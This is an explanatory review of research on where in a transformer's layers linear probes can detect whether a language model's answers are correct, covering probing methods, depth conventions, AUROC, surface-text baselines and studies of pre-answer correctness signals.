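# Where in a transformer's layers language models encode whether their own answers are correct

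## Layers, hidden states and what counts as a signal of correctness

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It produces an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The wording of a wrong answer may not reveal the error, but the network's internal values often differ enough between right and wrong answers for a small classifier to tell them apart. Researchers call such a difference a correctness signal. They study it partly to catch errors before a user relies on them and partly to learn what a model represents about its own knowledge. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are networks built as a stack of similar layers, so it makes sense to ask at which layers the signal appears.

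### How a hidden state passes through the layers

The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that runs to a few thousand entries in a mid-sized model. The vector then goes through the layers in order. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on the one token alone. Neither block replaces the vector; both add to it. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, write the step as

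h(l) = h(l−1) + att(l) + ffn(l)

where h(l) is the token's vector after layer l, and att(l) and ffn(l) are what the two blocks of that layer contribute. This vector h(l) is the hidden state, also known as the residual-stream state. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the latest token into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

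Because each block only adds to the vector, information added at layer 5 can still be present at layer 20 unless a layer in between cancelled it. A classifier that succeeds at layer 20 therefore does not show that the information was computed there. Attention lets a token's state draw on earlier tokens but not later ones.

### Counting depth

A layer number such as 18 means little by itself because models have different numbers of layers. The four open models that Rana (2026) studied in *The Shape of Wisdom*, for example, have 16, 28, 32 and 42. To compare models, researchers divide the layer number by the total number of layers and call the result normalised depth. Layer 18 of 28 has a normalised depth of 64%, which corresponds to layer 27 in the 42-layer model. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, use this scale to compare Qwen2.5 models with 0.5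 to 32 billion parameters. The scale is only a convention, and layers at the same normalised depth may do different things in different models. Rana found that the answer a model is about to give becomes readable at 47% of depth in Llama-3.1-8B but only at 71% in Qwen2.5-7B.

Rounding a fractional depth to a whole layer matters in small models. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, tried a series of fixed depths and reported that 0.60 was best for Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers. Sixty per cent of 16 is 9.6, which they rounded down to layer 9, at an actual depth of 56%. Rana rounded to the nearest layer in a model of the same size, so "60%" there means layer 10, or 62.5%. Each layer of such a model covers more than six percentage points, so Armstrong and colleagues' settings of 0.75 and 0.80 both give layer 12, and two points on their plot show the same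 measurement. Rounding has almost no effect in a 28-layer model, where 0.65 gives layer 18, at 64%.

Studies can also get the number of layers wrong. Armstrong and colleagues give Qwen2.5-7B 32 layers, but Rana counts 28, as do Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*. Armstrong and colleagues' best depth of 0.70 for that model is layer 19 (68%) if the error is only in the text, but layer 22 (79%) if their code also used 32. Studies also define zero depth differently. Ghosh and colleagues reserve 0% for the token vectors before any layer has run, whereas *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) puts 0 at the output of the first layer. A five-point gap between two studies is therefore too small to need a theoretical explanation.

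### Four things a label can mean

Suppose a model, asked ten times for the capital of Australia, answers "Sydney" nine times and "Canberra" once, and puts its confidence at 95%. This one question gives researchers four different labels: the statement "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true, the model's usual answer is wrong, its answers are highly consistent, and its stated confidence is high. Researchers have trained or tested classifiers on each of these labels, often in papers with similar titles.

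The oldest target in work on hidden states is whether a given statement is true. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, gave models sentences labelled true or false, such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba". Studies that attach a ready-made answer to a question also test the truth of a given statement, even when they use the term "correctness". Armstrong and colleagues score supplied answers in this way, and *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes its results as "teacher-forced", which means that the researchers supplied the text and the model only processed it.

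The correctness of a model's own answer is a different target from the correctness of text it is given, even though a model usually has no explicit mark that separates tokens it wrote from tokens it received. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that models of every size could sort a smaller model's answers into right and wrong more easily than their own. A model's own errors are harder to detect because they are wrong answers to which it gave relatively high probability. To label the correctness of a model's own answers, researchers have to let the model answer and then grade the result. Liu and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B answer each question once, asked a larger model to judge the answer under three different instructions, and kept only the answers on which all three verdicts agreed. Human graders matched the labels on 98 of 100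 items.

Output consistency is easy to measure because it needs no answer key. Ghosh and colleagues sampled ten answers per question, measured how much they differed in meaning (the semantic entropy), and labelled a question "inconsistent" if its entropy was above the median for that model and dataset. About half the questions therefore count as consistent, even for a model that gets most of them wrong. Consistency often correlates with correctness, but a model that gives the same wrong answer all ten times also counts as consistent.

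Stated confidence is the confidence in a model's output when it is prompted for it. Fu and colleagues ask the model whether it can answer a question correctly and compute J = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)) from the probabilities of the two replies. If P(yes) is 0.6 and P(no) is 0.2, J is 0.75. A separate variable, Y, is 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if not. They call a high J on a wrong answer an "illusion" and a low J on a question the model would have answered correctly an "omission".

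Ghosh and colleagues compared three ways of asking a model how confident it is and found that its reports can be inconsistent. Confidence given as a number from 0 to 100 had a correlation of only 0.13 with confidence given as one of five verbal labels. Of 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher, yet the model declined to answer more than a quarter of those same questions when wrong answers lost points. A layer that predicts stated confidence does not necessarily predict correctness.

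### Three places to read

Each hidden state belongs to a particular token as well as a layer, so reporting the layer means little without also reporting the token. The earliest useful token is the last one in the question (in practice, the last one in the prompt). At that point the model has processed the whole question but written none of its answer, so any signal of correctness is a prediction. It is easy to contaminate this measurement by accident. An early version of Ghosh and colleagues' software kept recording after the model had begun to answer, so later tokens leaked into what should have been a measurement of the question alone. They fixed the bug and added a test for it.

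On the answer tokens, the hidden state also reflects which answer the model chose, and a classifier can exploit that choice. Researchers use the state at one answer token or average the states across all of them. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) uses later tokens: the end-of-sequence token, which closes a text, and the tokens of a true/false evaluation. A signal there may come from something like checking a finished answer rather than predicting whether a future answer will be correct. A late layer at the question and an early layer after the answer are therefore not competing locations for the same quantity.

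### Probes, sweeps and AUROC

The classifier that does the reading is a probe. Researchers freeze the model, collect hidden states for questions with known labels, and train the probe on those states. Most probes are linear: they multiply each entry of the hidden state by a weight and add up the results. Logistic regression finds the weights by fitting them to the labels and turns the sum into a probability,

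p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

with h the hidden state, w the weights and b a constant. A simpler recipe averages the states of the right answers, averages those of the wrong answers, and takes the difference between the two averages as w. A new state then scores higher the further it lies towards the "right" side. The simple recipe gives away little. In Armstrong and colleagues' tests with fifty training questions, the two methods came within 2.1 percentage points of each other. A linear probe that fails, on the other hand, shows only that no straight-line rule worked with that data. The information could be there in another form.

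A layer sweep repeats this procedure at every layer, or every few layers, and plots the score against depth. Studies then summarise the curve by its onset depth, where the score first passes a chosen threshold, or its peak depth, where the score is highest.

The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the fraction of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the probe scores the right answer higher, with a tie counting as half. For example, if a probe gives three right answers 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two wrong answers 0.6 and 0.2, there are six pairs. The right answer scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

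Accuracy can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. In *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026), probes for correctness reached 74% to 79% accuracy, but always guessing the more common label would have scored 75%. On AUROC, that strategy scores 0.5, the same as chance. AUROC does not measure calibration, which is whether answers given a score of 0.8 are right four times out of five. Fu and colleagues' J predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.52 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, barely above chance, and 0.82 in the 32-billion-parameter model.

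### Where the work began

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic asked in 2022 whether models can predict which questions they will answer correctly. One measure, P(True), is the probability a model assigns to "true" when given a proposed answer. The other, P(IK), for "I know", is estimated before the model answers. To train the P(IK) predictor, they sampled 30 answers to each question, used the share of correct ones as the label, and added an output to the network that predicts this share from the question's last token. A 52-billion-parameter model trained on trivia questions reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions and 0.928 on arithmetic, but only 0.606 on a word-completion test.

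This result does not show at what depth the model encodes correctness, because the extra output sat on top of the network and training changed the entire model, whereas a probe would have left it frozen. The experimenters also raised an objection, repeated in the field since, that such a predictor might learn how hard a question is in general instead of whether this model can answer it. They partly answered the objection by comparing two models of similar ability and finding that each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's.

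Azaria and Mitchell compared five layers in each of two frozen 32-layer models, OPT-6.7b and LLaMA2-7b. They recorded hidden states for 6,084 true and false sentences about six topics, then trained a classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth. The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, not a linear probe. Layer 20 gave the highest accuracy in OPT (71%), and layer 16 did in LLaMA2 (83%). When they tested the OPT classifier on 245 sentences that OPT itself had written, layer 28 did best and layer 20 dropped to fourth of five. Azaria and Mitchell had no good explanation for the change. The result suggests that the best layer for classifying supplied statements may not be the best for classifying a model's own output.

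Their classifier still works fairly well as a detector. Liu and colleagues re-ran it on Qwen3.5-9B, with the model answering from memory, and got an AUROC of 0.795. Whether language models have self-knowledge more broadly is less settled, and the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) cites studies on both sides.

### The best layer is a biased choice

Azaria and Mitchell's figures of 71% and 83% each come from the best of five layers, chosen on the same sentences used for the final score. This inflates the result, because the best layer's score is partly luck. If 32 layers all had a true AUROC of 0.70 and were tested on 300 questions, half answered correctly, chance would typically move each measured score by about 0.03. If the layers' errors were independent, the highest score would be about 0.76, and one layer would wrongly appear better than the rest. Neighbouring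 layers hold similar states, so their errors are correlated and the real bias is smaller. The bias in Azaria and Mitchell's figures is probably small, since they compared only five layers and the best led by at least two points.

Choosing the layer on separate data avoids this problem. Armstrong and colleagues set aside a fifth of their questions for this purpose. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) uses cross-validation, which tests a probe on each part of the labelled data in turn after training it on the rest. *Adaptive Transfer of Representational Signatures for LLM Reliability Detection* (2026) picks the layer using only other datasets or subjects. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) shows that the layer can also be fixed in advance. In three models, using the layer at two-thirds of depth lowered AUROC by at most 0.013 compared with the best layer of the sweep. *Generalizable Probes*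 ranks layers on validation data, but includes only those that had already proved significant on the test set, so the test set still indirectly affects the choice.

Even a fairly measured peak can reveal little about where the signal is located. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), scores on PopQA, a set of factual questions, stay within 0.01 of the maximum from three-eighths of depth upward in two of three models. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports an extreme case in which several late layers score 1.000 on a synthetic test, so the choice of best layer is arbitrary. For curves like these, the depth at which the plateau begins is more informative than the peak.

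### Readable and used

Probing means training a classifier to read a property from a model's hidden states. Activation patching means copying a hidden state from one run of the model into another to see whether the output changes. A successful probe shows that the information can be read from the hidden states, but not that the model uses it. Showing that the model uses it requires changing the states, by patching or another method, and observing the model's behaviour.

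Information can be readable from a model's hidden states without the model using it to produce its answer. In Rana's models, the answer is partly readable one layer before the point where it becomes plain. Comparing the hidden states at that earlier layer with typical states for each answer identified the model's reply in 28% to 35% of questions, against 6% to 8% when the answers were shuffled. Yet when Rana shifted the states of wrongly answered questions towards the right answer at depths before the answer becomes plain, at most 1% of the replies became correct. Liu and colleagues accordingly call their map of correctness signals "predictive rather than mechanistic". A probe can even predict correctness from the wording of the question alone if some kinds of question are harder than others.

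## What the early layers carry: surface features, syntax and question wording

Probes on the first few layers of a transformer often predict something about the coming answer, but in most of the cases researchers have checked, the wording of the question predicts it about as well. In a common account of transformers, early layers encode the identity of the words and the grammar of the sentence, middle layers encode its meaning, and late layers encode the word the model is about to produce. On this account, a correctness signal should not appear before the middle layers, because the early layers don't yet encode what the question means.

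### Where the account comes from

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) studied BERT, an older transformer that takes in a whole sentence at once and fills in missing words. They froze a 24-layer version and trained probes for eight labelling tasks, from parts of speech to coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). They located each task in two ways. First, they trained a probe on a weighted average of all layers and recorded which layers received the most weight. Second, they trained a series of probes, starting with the token vectors alone and adding one layer at a time, and recorded how much each new layer improved the score. Both measures placed parts of speech first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. The title refers to the separate language-processing programs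 that engineers used to chain together in roughly that order.

The order of the tasks doesn't establish which layers handle them, however, and the paper supports "syntax is early" less than the common account suggests. The weights were highest at layers 9 to 20, or 38% to 83% of depth. Most examples became solvable much earlier, within the first seven layers, which Tenney and colleagues attribute to "heuristic shortcuts". Probes got 89% of part-of-speech tags right from the token vectors, before any layer had run. Individual sentences also broke the order. In one about a baseball player who "smoked Toronto", the probe first labelled Toronto a city, and changed the label to a sports team only after the word's role in the sentence had become readable.

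Later reviews placed syntax mainly in the middle layers. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) reported a wide consensus that syntactic information is most prominent in BERT's middle layers, with word order in lower layers. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 papers, including 56 probing studies that reported which layers syntax was easiest to read from. These studies most often named the middle layers, but typically described the encoding there as "stronger, rather than exclusive". BERT supplied 30% of the results in the review, so much of the evidence comes from a model unlike those that answer questions today.

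### Syntax in newer models

Modern Greek allows a cleaner test than English because its case endings mark subject and object, so a speaker can put the verb before or after the subject without changing the meaning. In *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*, Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026) ran 128 Greek sentences through Llama-Krikri-8B, a 32-layer model. The sentences differed in whether the subject or the verb came first inside a relative clause. A probe received only the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of the hidden-state values after the start of the clause. It distinguished the two orders from the early layers onward, did best in the middle layers and fell towards chance in the last ones. On the tokens before the clause, which do not reveal the order, it stayed at chance at every layer.

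Zacharopoulos and colleagues also trained one probe on layers 20 to 31 and tested it on the earlier layers. Its AUROC fell below 0.5, so it tended to rank the sentences the wrong way round, and the signs of the probe weights flipped at about layer 22. They conclude that the late layers recode the word order instead of merely losing it. They stress that the late probe classified 99.3% of the verb-first sentences as subject-first, but it also gave that label to 98.0% of the subject-first sentences, and a general shift in the values between layers could produce both results. The low AUROC is better evidence of recoding because it depends only on the ranking. For work on correctness, this means that a probe fitted at one depth can fail at another even when the information is present at both.

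Syntactic information does not always decline in the late layers. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, studied the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 without training a classifier. They compared pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, and pairs of paraphrases. Their similarity score is 0 if the two sets of hidden states are arranged independently and 1 if each sentence has the same nearest neighbour in both. The pairs with shared grammar scored above 0.7 at every layer when the comparison preserved token order. The paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and clearly dropped again only at the last layer. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, probed for who is to leave in sentences like "John promised Mary to leave". In Qwen3 models, the probes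 could recover the answer through the final layers, although the test had only 48 items. Syntax is therefore available in the early layers but also in later ones. The claim that meaning belongs to the middle layers is better supported.

Early layers also carry some information about the coming output. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in two 32-billion-parameter models, a readout from layer 1 ranks the eventual next token first about 20% of the time, out of a vocabulary of roughly 100,000. Some of these hits may be common words, since *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that early layers promote frequent tokens as a statistical guess, which later layers revise to fit the context.

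The early layers separate grammatical words such as "the" from content words. In *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026), the correlation between a token's type and its geometric behaviour in these layers reaches 0.8. The early layers also join the pieces of rare words, which models split into several tokens and must reassemble before they can treat each word as a unit. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) finds that, across twelve models, most of this joining happens in the first 6% to 30% of the layers. If a model has not yet assembled an obscure person's name at layer 1, it is unlikely to have retrieved that person's birthplace, so a probe that predicts success at that depth is probably using other information.

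### How early a probe can predict consistency

Ghosh and colleagues measured this onset directly in five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They tested each model on 500 questions from each of six sets. Three sets tested factual recall: PopQA questions about popular subjects, PopQA questions about unpopular ones, and SimpleQA, which was written to be hard. The other three tested multi-step reasoning: grade-school word problems from GSM8K, and the easier and harder levels of the MATH competition problems. The probe read the last token of the prompt and predicted output consistency, not correctness, and they warn against reading the results as the depth at which a model "knows it is right".

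Before seeing results, the researchers pre-registered the hypothesis that the signal would appear earlier for retrieval than for reasoning, along with the rule for passing it. The planned test used five depths (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%) and defined the onset as the first depth with an AUROC of at least 0.65. The onset for reasoning was 13.6 percentage points deeper than for retrieval (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 27.3), so the hypothesis passed. Their own audit nevertheless judged the result fragile because onsets could take only three values, a permutation test gave p = 0.052, and removing two GSM8K results cut the gap to 6.1 points.

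The researchers measured again at 21 depths, five percentage points apart. They now counted a depth as the onset only if both it and the next depth reached 0.65, so that a single high score by chance was less likely to count. They set this rule before the new sweep but after seeing the first results, so the follow-up was not pre-registered. Twenty-four combinations passed the validity checks. In retrieval, nine of the eleven onsets were at 5% of depth, which is layer 1 or 2, and the other two were at 15%, for a mean of 6.8%. The thirteen reasoning onsets ranged from 5% to 60%, with a mean of 28.1%. The gap between the two means had grown to 21.3 points, with an interval of 9.7 to 33.1 and p = 0.004. Larger models did not have reliably earlier onsets, contrary to another of the researchers' predictions.

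GSM8K accounts for much of the gap. Its four onsets are 30%, 40%, 60% and 60%, and without them the gap shrinks to 12.6 points, with an interval whose lower bound is 1.3. The harder MATH problems have onsets of 5%, 5%, 5% and 15%, almost the same as retrieval. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning itself delays the signal, since harder problems should then show it later than easier ones. Ghosh and colleagues say they have no confirmed explanation for the early onsets in MATH, though their surface baseline suggests one.

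### The surface baseline, step by step

A surface baseline is a predictor that has access to the text but not to the model's hidden states. Ghosh and colleagues used TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, which turns a question into a list of weighted word counts. In its simplest form the weight of a word is

count in the question × log(N / n)

where N is the number of training questions and n is the number that contain the word. With 300 training questions, a word that occurs in 150 of them gets a factor of log 2, or about 0.7, and a word that occurs in 3 gets log 100, or about 4.6. Distinctive words therefore count for more, and word order does not count at all.

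A logistic regression then learns from these lists to predict the same labels as the probe, and both are scored on the same held-out questions. If a model answers consistently about capitals but inconsistently about film directors, the word "director" predicts inconsistency. The regression can use that word without access to what the model has retrieved about a particular film. A probe on the hidden states could do the same, because attention carries information about the question's words into the last token's hidden state from the first layer on.

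In nine of the eleven retrieval combinations, the word-count classifier scored higher than the probe at its onset layer. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on unpopular PopQA subjects, the classifier's AUROC was 0.788, compared with 0.697 for the layer-1 probe. Some of the other margins are tiny, such as 0.868 against 0.867 in the 3-billion-parameter model. Each AUROC is based on about 100 questions and has a standard error of roughly 0.04 to 0.05, so it is safer to conclude that the two predictors are about equally good than that the word-count classifier is better.

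The baseline also lines up with the onsets. Averaging the combinations that Ghosh and colleagues report gives the following:

| Questions | Combinations | Mean onset depth | Mean AUROC of word-count classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual retrieval | 11 | 6.8% | 0.81 |
| MATH, harder levels | 4 | 7.5% | 0.71 |
| MATH, easier levels | 5 | 29.0% | 0.66 |
| GSM8K | 4 | 47.5% | 0.55 |

The better the words alone predict consistency, the earlier the probe passes 0.65. The word-count classifier scores above 0.65 in all fourteen combinations with an onset at 5%, and no onset comes before 15% in the six combinations where it scores below 0.65. This fits the idea that early layers mostly carry the wording of the question and deeper layers compute anything further. Much of the difference between retrieval and reasoning questions may therefore come from how well their wording predicts consistency,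 but four groups are too few to confirm this, and they differ in other ways too.

To show that early layers encode whether the model can answer, a probe there must outperform a good text classifier, and for factual retrieval at 5% of depth it usually does not. Equal scores do not prove that the two predictors use the same information, but they give no reason to think the probe uses anything more. Probes do better deeper in the network, where their peak AUROC in retrieval averages 0.88, against 0.81 for the text classifier. That comparison favours the probe because it takes the best of 21 depths, and the validity check kept only combinations in which some depth beat the baseline. The extra information could also still concern the question. For example, a word-count classifier cannot tell whether an unfamiliar name belongs to a famous person, whereas the model may represent fame without representing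 whether it has the answer.

### When the label is correctness

A probe trained to predict whether a model's answer is correct may rely on cues such as the question's domain and type, which *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) calls "question-side shortcuts". Such a probe may predict failure on a question about Abraham Lincoln because the model does badly on similar questions, even if the model has stored the relevant fact.

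Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, built stricter baselines for a set of 784 questions. The baselines used word counts as well as features such as the question's length, the year it mentions, its subject area, and a human label for its expected difficulty. Probes on the last prompt token of Qwen3-1.7B predicted correctness with 82.4% accuracy at the best layer, 18 of 28. Always guessing "not correct" would have scored 70.0%, and the strongest baseline scored 80.0%. The probe beat that baseline by 2.4 points, less than the variation between test folds.

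On the 153 questions about obscure facts, the probe scored highest at layer 7, with 80.5%. This is weak evidence of an early correctness signal, because a classifier that used only features of the text scored 83.0%. The probe's scores at all depths were also within one standard deviation of its best, so the early peak doesn't show where the model encodes correctness.

Wording does not fully explain every probe's accuracy. On balanced samples of PopQA, Kazei found that hidden states added 4.4 points to the strongest baseline for Qwen3-1.7B and 24.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B. Llama refuses many more questions, and the probe's label counted refusals as not correct, but the margin was still 20.8 points with refusals excluded. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a classifier using word counts and lengths for both question and answer reached an AUROC of only 0.585 when predicting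 whether the model's second answer was correct. Surface baselines have to be rerun for each model and dataset, and even where one scores low, a stronger text classifier might do better.

### What a probe at the token embedding controls for

Another common check applies the probe at layer 0, to the token vectors before any layer has run. What this tests depends on which tokens the probe reads. Ghosh and colleagues read only the last token of the prompt and required an AUROC within 0.10 of 0.5. For a chat model, a fixed template ends every prompt with the same token, so its layer-0 vector is identical for all questions and the probe cannot tell them apart. A higher score would suggest a leak or a bug. They dropped one combination, the 7-billion-parameter base model on the harder MATH problems, which scored 0.634. Base models received the question without a template, so their last token presumably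 varied with the question.

Wording could still explain a probe's results even if the probe passes this control. The control shows that the last token contains no information about the question at layer 0, but attention has brought some in by layer 1. The retrieval probes passed the control and still did no better than word counts a layer or two later.

A layer-0 probe with access to the words of the text is itself a surface baseline. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) gives an example from a different task, classifying written descriptions into ten emotions. A probe on the token vectors was right 54.5% of the time and a TF-IDF classifier 54.6%, compared with 10% for guessing. The probe at layer 11 reached 63.6%, so more than four-fifths of its advantage over guessing was already available from the words.

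### Separating the right answer from its stand-ins

A surface baseline can only catch shortcuts that someone has thought to include. Another approach is to test the probe on cases where the shortcut and the target disagree. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, did this with a 12-layer transformer trained from scratch on a puzzle. Each prompt shows three arbitrary tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB, followed by two new tokens that the model must complete in the same pattern. The correct completion of "x y" is x after "k m k" and y after "k m m". The first query token plays role A.

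The query in the probing test always contained the same two tokens, in either order. Li and Webb trained a probe at the last position to predict whether one of them, x, was the right completion, using only ABA prompts. In those prompts x is right exactly when it plays role A, so the probe could learn either x's correctness or its role. In ABB prompts x is right when it plays role B, so testing the probe on them shows which property it learned. Li and Webb also trained on ABB prompts and tested on ABA prompts, then averaged the results from both directions.

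In layers 0 to 4, the probe's predictions matched the token's role, not the right answer, in every case. They matched the role in 71% of cases at layer 5 and 27% at layer 6, and the right answer in the rest. From layer 7 onward, the eighth of twelve layers, they matched the right answer in every case. If Li and Webb had tested the probe only on the rule it was trained on, its success in the early layers would have looked like knowledge of the answer.

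The last token of the query always plays role B, and only two tokens are possible, so its identity alone determines which one plays role A. This is a simpler explanation of the early result than theirs, which is that the model represents roles abstractly. The experiment is also a limited guide to correctness signals, because it concerns which token is right, not whether the model's own answer is right, and because the small model applies the rule by a different mechanism from the one earlier work found in pretrained language models.

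### What "no correctness signal in early layers" can mean

The claim that early layers carry only surface features can rest on different findings. Sometimes a probe performed at chance on the token embedding. If the probe always reads the same last token, this result is guaranteed because the embedding is identical for every question, so it is not evidence about layer 1. In other cases a probe predicts the label from early layers, but a text classifier also predicts it. The early layers then carry a predictive signal, but the signal does not show access to the model's knowledge. This is the usual result for factual retrieval in Qwen2.5, although the label there was consistency rather than correctness.

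Often nobody has tested the early layers. Azaria and Mitchell compared five layers, all in the upper half of the network. The first test by Ghosh and colleagues measured nothing between 0% and 25% of depth, so it could not have found the onsets at 5% that the finer sweep revealed. A late onset also does not show that the earlier layers were at chance, because with a threshold of 0.65, a layer that scores 0.64 counts as having no signal.

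## Probes read before the model has answered

A probe at the last token of a question predicts whether the model will answer correctly before it starts answering. If researchers always take the most probable next token, the prompt determines the entire answer, and therefore whether it will be right. If they sample at random, the same hidden state can lead to a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next, which limits how accurate any probe can be.

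A probe can use several kinds of information to predict whether the model will answer correctly. After the last layer, a linear map and a softmax turn the hidden state into probabilities for the first answer token, so a probe at that depth can detect how the answer will begin. In the middle layers, it may detect the answer itself, how familiar the subject is, or only that the model usually gets this kind of question wrong. A high AUROC does not show which of these the probe is using.

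### Some questions are hard for every model

The main confound for probes read before the answer is that they can predict correctness from the type of question, without any information about the particular model. Suppose half the questions in a test are about capital cities and half about villages, and every model gets 90% of the first half right and 10% of the second. If we pair each correctly answered question with each incorrectly answered one, a predictor that can only tell capitals from villages will score the correctly answered question higher in 81% of pairs and tie in another 18%, which gives an AUROC of 0.90 for every model.

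Real models find many of the same questions difficult. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) collected 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, with a question about each in Arabic and in English. They sampled eight answers per question from each of five models with 8 to 120 billion parameters. They counted a fact as known if at least 75% of the answers were right and as unknown if fewer than 25% were. Depending on the model and language, 67% to 93% of the facts were unknown.

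The Jaccard overlap between two models is the number of facts unknown to both divided by the number unknown to at least one. It was 0.75 to 0.91 for models from different families. Much of that is chance, since two models that each missed 90% of the facts independently would have an overlap of 0.82 (0.81/0.99). The measured overlaps were 1.1 to 1.6 times the chance level. Known facts overlapped less, at 0.16 to 0.61, but this was 5 to 12 times the chance level. So what models know is also partly shared, despite the paper's title. Using one model's list of unknown facts to predict another's gave a precision of 0.76 to 0.99, which is 4 to 22 percentage points better than calling every fact unknown.

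Hidden states also encode difficulty well. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained probes on the same pre-answer states to predict how hard people find a question and how often the model gets it right. The rank correlation (1 for a perfect predicted order, 0 for an unrelated one) was 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty but only 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate. Noise may explain part of the gap, because success rates estimated from a limited number of attempts are unreliable. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) suggests noise as an explanation for a similar gap, between 0.88 for competition problems with human ratings and 0.58 for GSM8K problems with ratings derived from language models' results.

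Both probes in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* beat baselines that used the question's length or word counts. A probe can therefore beat these baselines and still be detecting general difficulty. The success probes performed steadily worse as GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model, ran at higher reasoning levels, which would be expected if more of the outcome then depends on computation after the question.

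### Predicting success on factual questions

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of a pre-answer probe on factual questions. They used six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and always took the most probable token, so each question had a single answer to grade. Their probe's direction is the difference between the model's average states for questions it answered correctly and those it answered incorrectly. They used 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, to choose which layer to probe in each model, and the remaining questions to train and test the probe.

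The direction's AUROC was 0.73 to 0.83 on unseen trivia questions. Without retraining, the same direction also worked on other kinds of question, reaching 0.73 to 0.88 on which country a city is in, 0.68 to 0.83 on the birth years of notable people, and 0.59 to 0.77 on which country won an Olympic event. About 160 trivia questions were enough to find a useful direction, and 2,560 did as well as the full set of more than 48,000.

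Text classifiers did better than the probe on trivia and mostly worse elsewhere. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained them on embeddings, vectors that a separate OpenAI model computes from the question's text. The best text classifier on trivia, an ensemble of decision trees, scored 0.83 to 0.90 and beat the probe for all six models, but it scored only 0.52 to 0.62 on birth years. A logistic regression on the same embeddings transferred better, but the probe still beat it by 7 to 22 points on cities. The Olympic results are less clear, and the text classifier beat the probe for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, by 0.622 to 0.586.

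The hidden states evidently contain useful information that a text classifier doesn't learn from trivia. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues interpret it as a signal of the model's own competence, but it may instead reflect how famous the subject is. Among the birth years Mistral 7B got right, Charles Darwin's and Albert Einstein's had the highest scores. One wrong answer with a high score was for the writer A. A. Milne, whose birth year the model gave as 1892 instead of 1882. Fame is relevant to questions about cities and people as well as trivia, and it makes questions easier for every model. A test could separate the two explanations by checking whether a direction from one model predicts another model's successes as well as its own, much as Kadavath and colleagues did with two models in 2022.

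The trivia direction had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.86 on simple sums such as 5 plus 2. It failed on GSM8K word problems, scoring 0.50 to 0.60, and training on more trivia questions didn't help. Training on GSM8K gave decent scores, so the hidden states contain a signal for these problems, but mostly along other directions. The models solved only 11% to 44% of the problems, which is low for models of this kind and suggests that they mostly answered without writing out the steps.

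Aijaz and colleagues got higher scores with an easier contrast. They probed three of their models on 5,000 facts each, half known and half unknown. They included only unknown facts for which all eight answers were wrong, and left out everything between known and unknown. The probe, a linear classifier on the last prompt token, reached a peak AUROC of 0.953 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.923 in Gemma-4-12B and 0.890 in Gemma-4-31B. The AUROC should be lower in a system that has to handle every question, including those a model gets right half the time.

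Their controls exclude some simple explanations. The AUROC was about 0.5 both at layer 0 and when they shuffled the labels. Question length alone gave at most 0.58, and the subject's popularity, measured by page views, gave at most 0.60. In the largest model, matching known and unknown questions by length lowered the probe's score from 0.890 to 0.831. The layer-0 result is weak evidence here too, since chat prompts all end in the same token. They also had no classifier trained on the question's words, although the facts came from 13 subject areas that models may not know equally well. The popularity control tests directly for the effect of fame, but page views only loosely indicate how often a fact occurs in training text.

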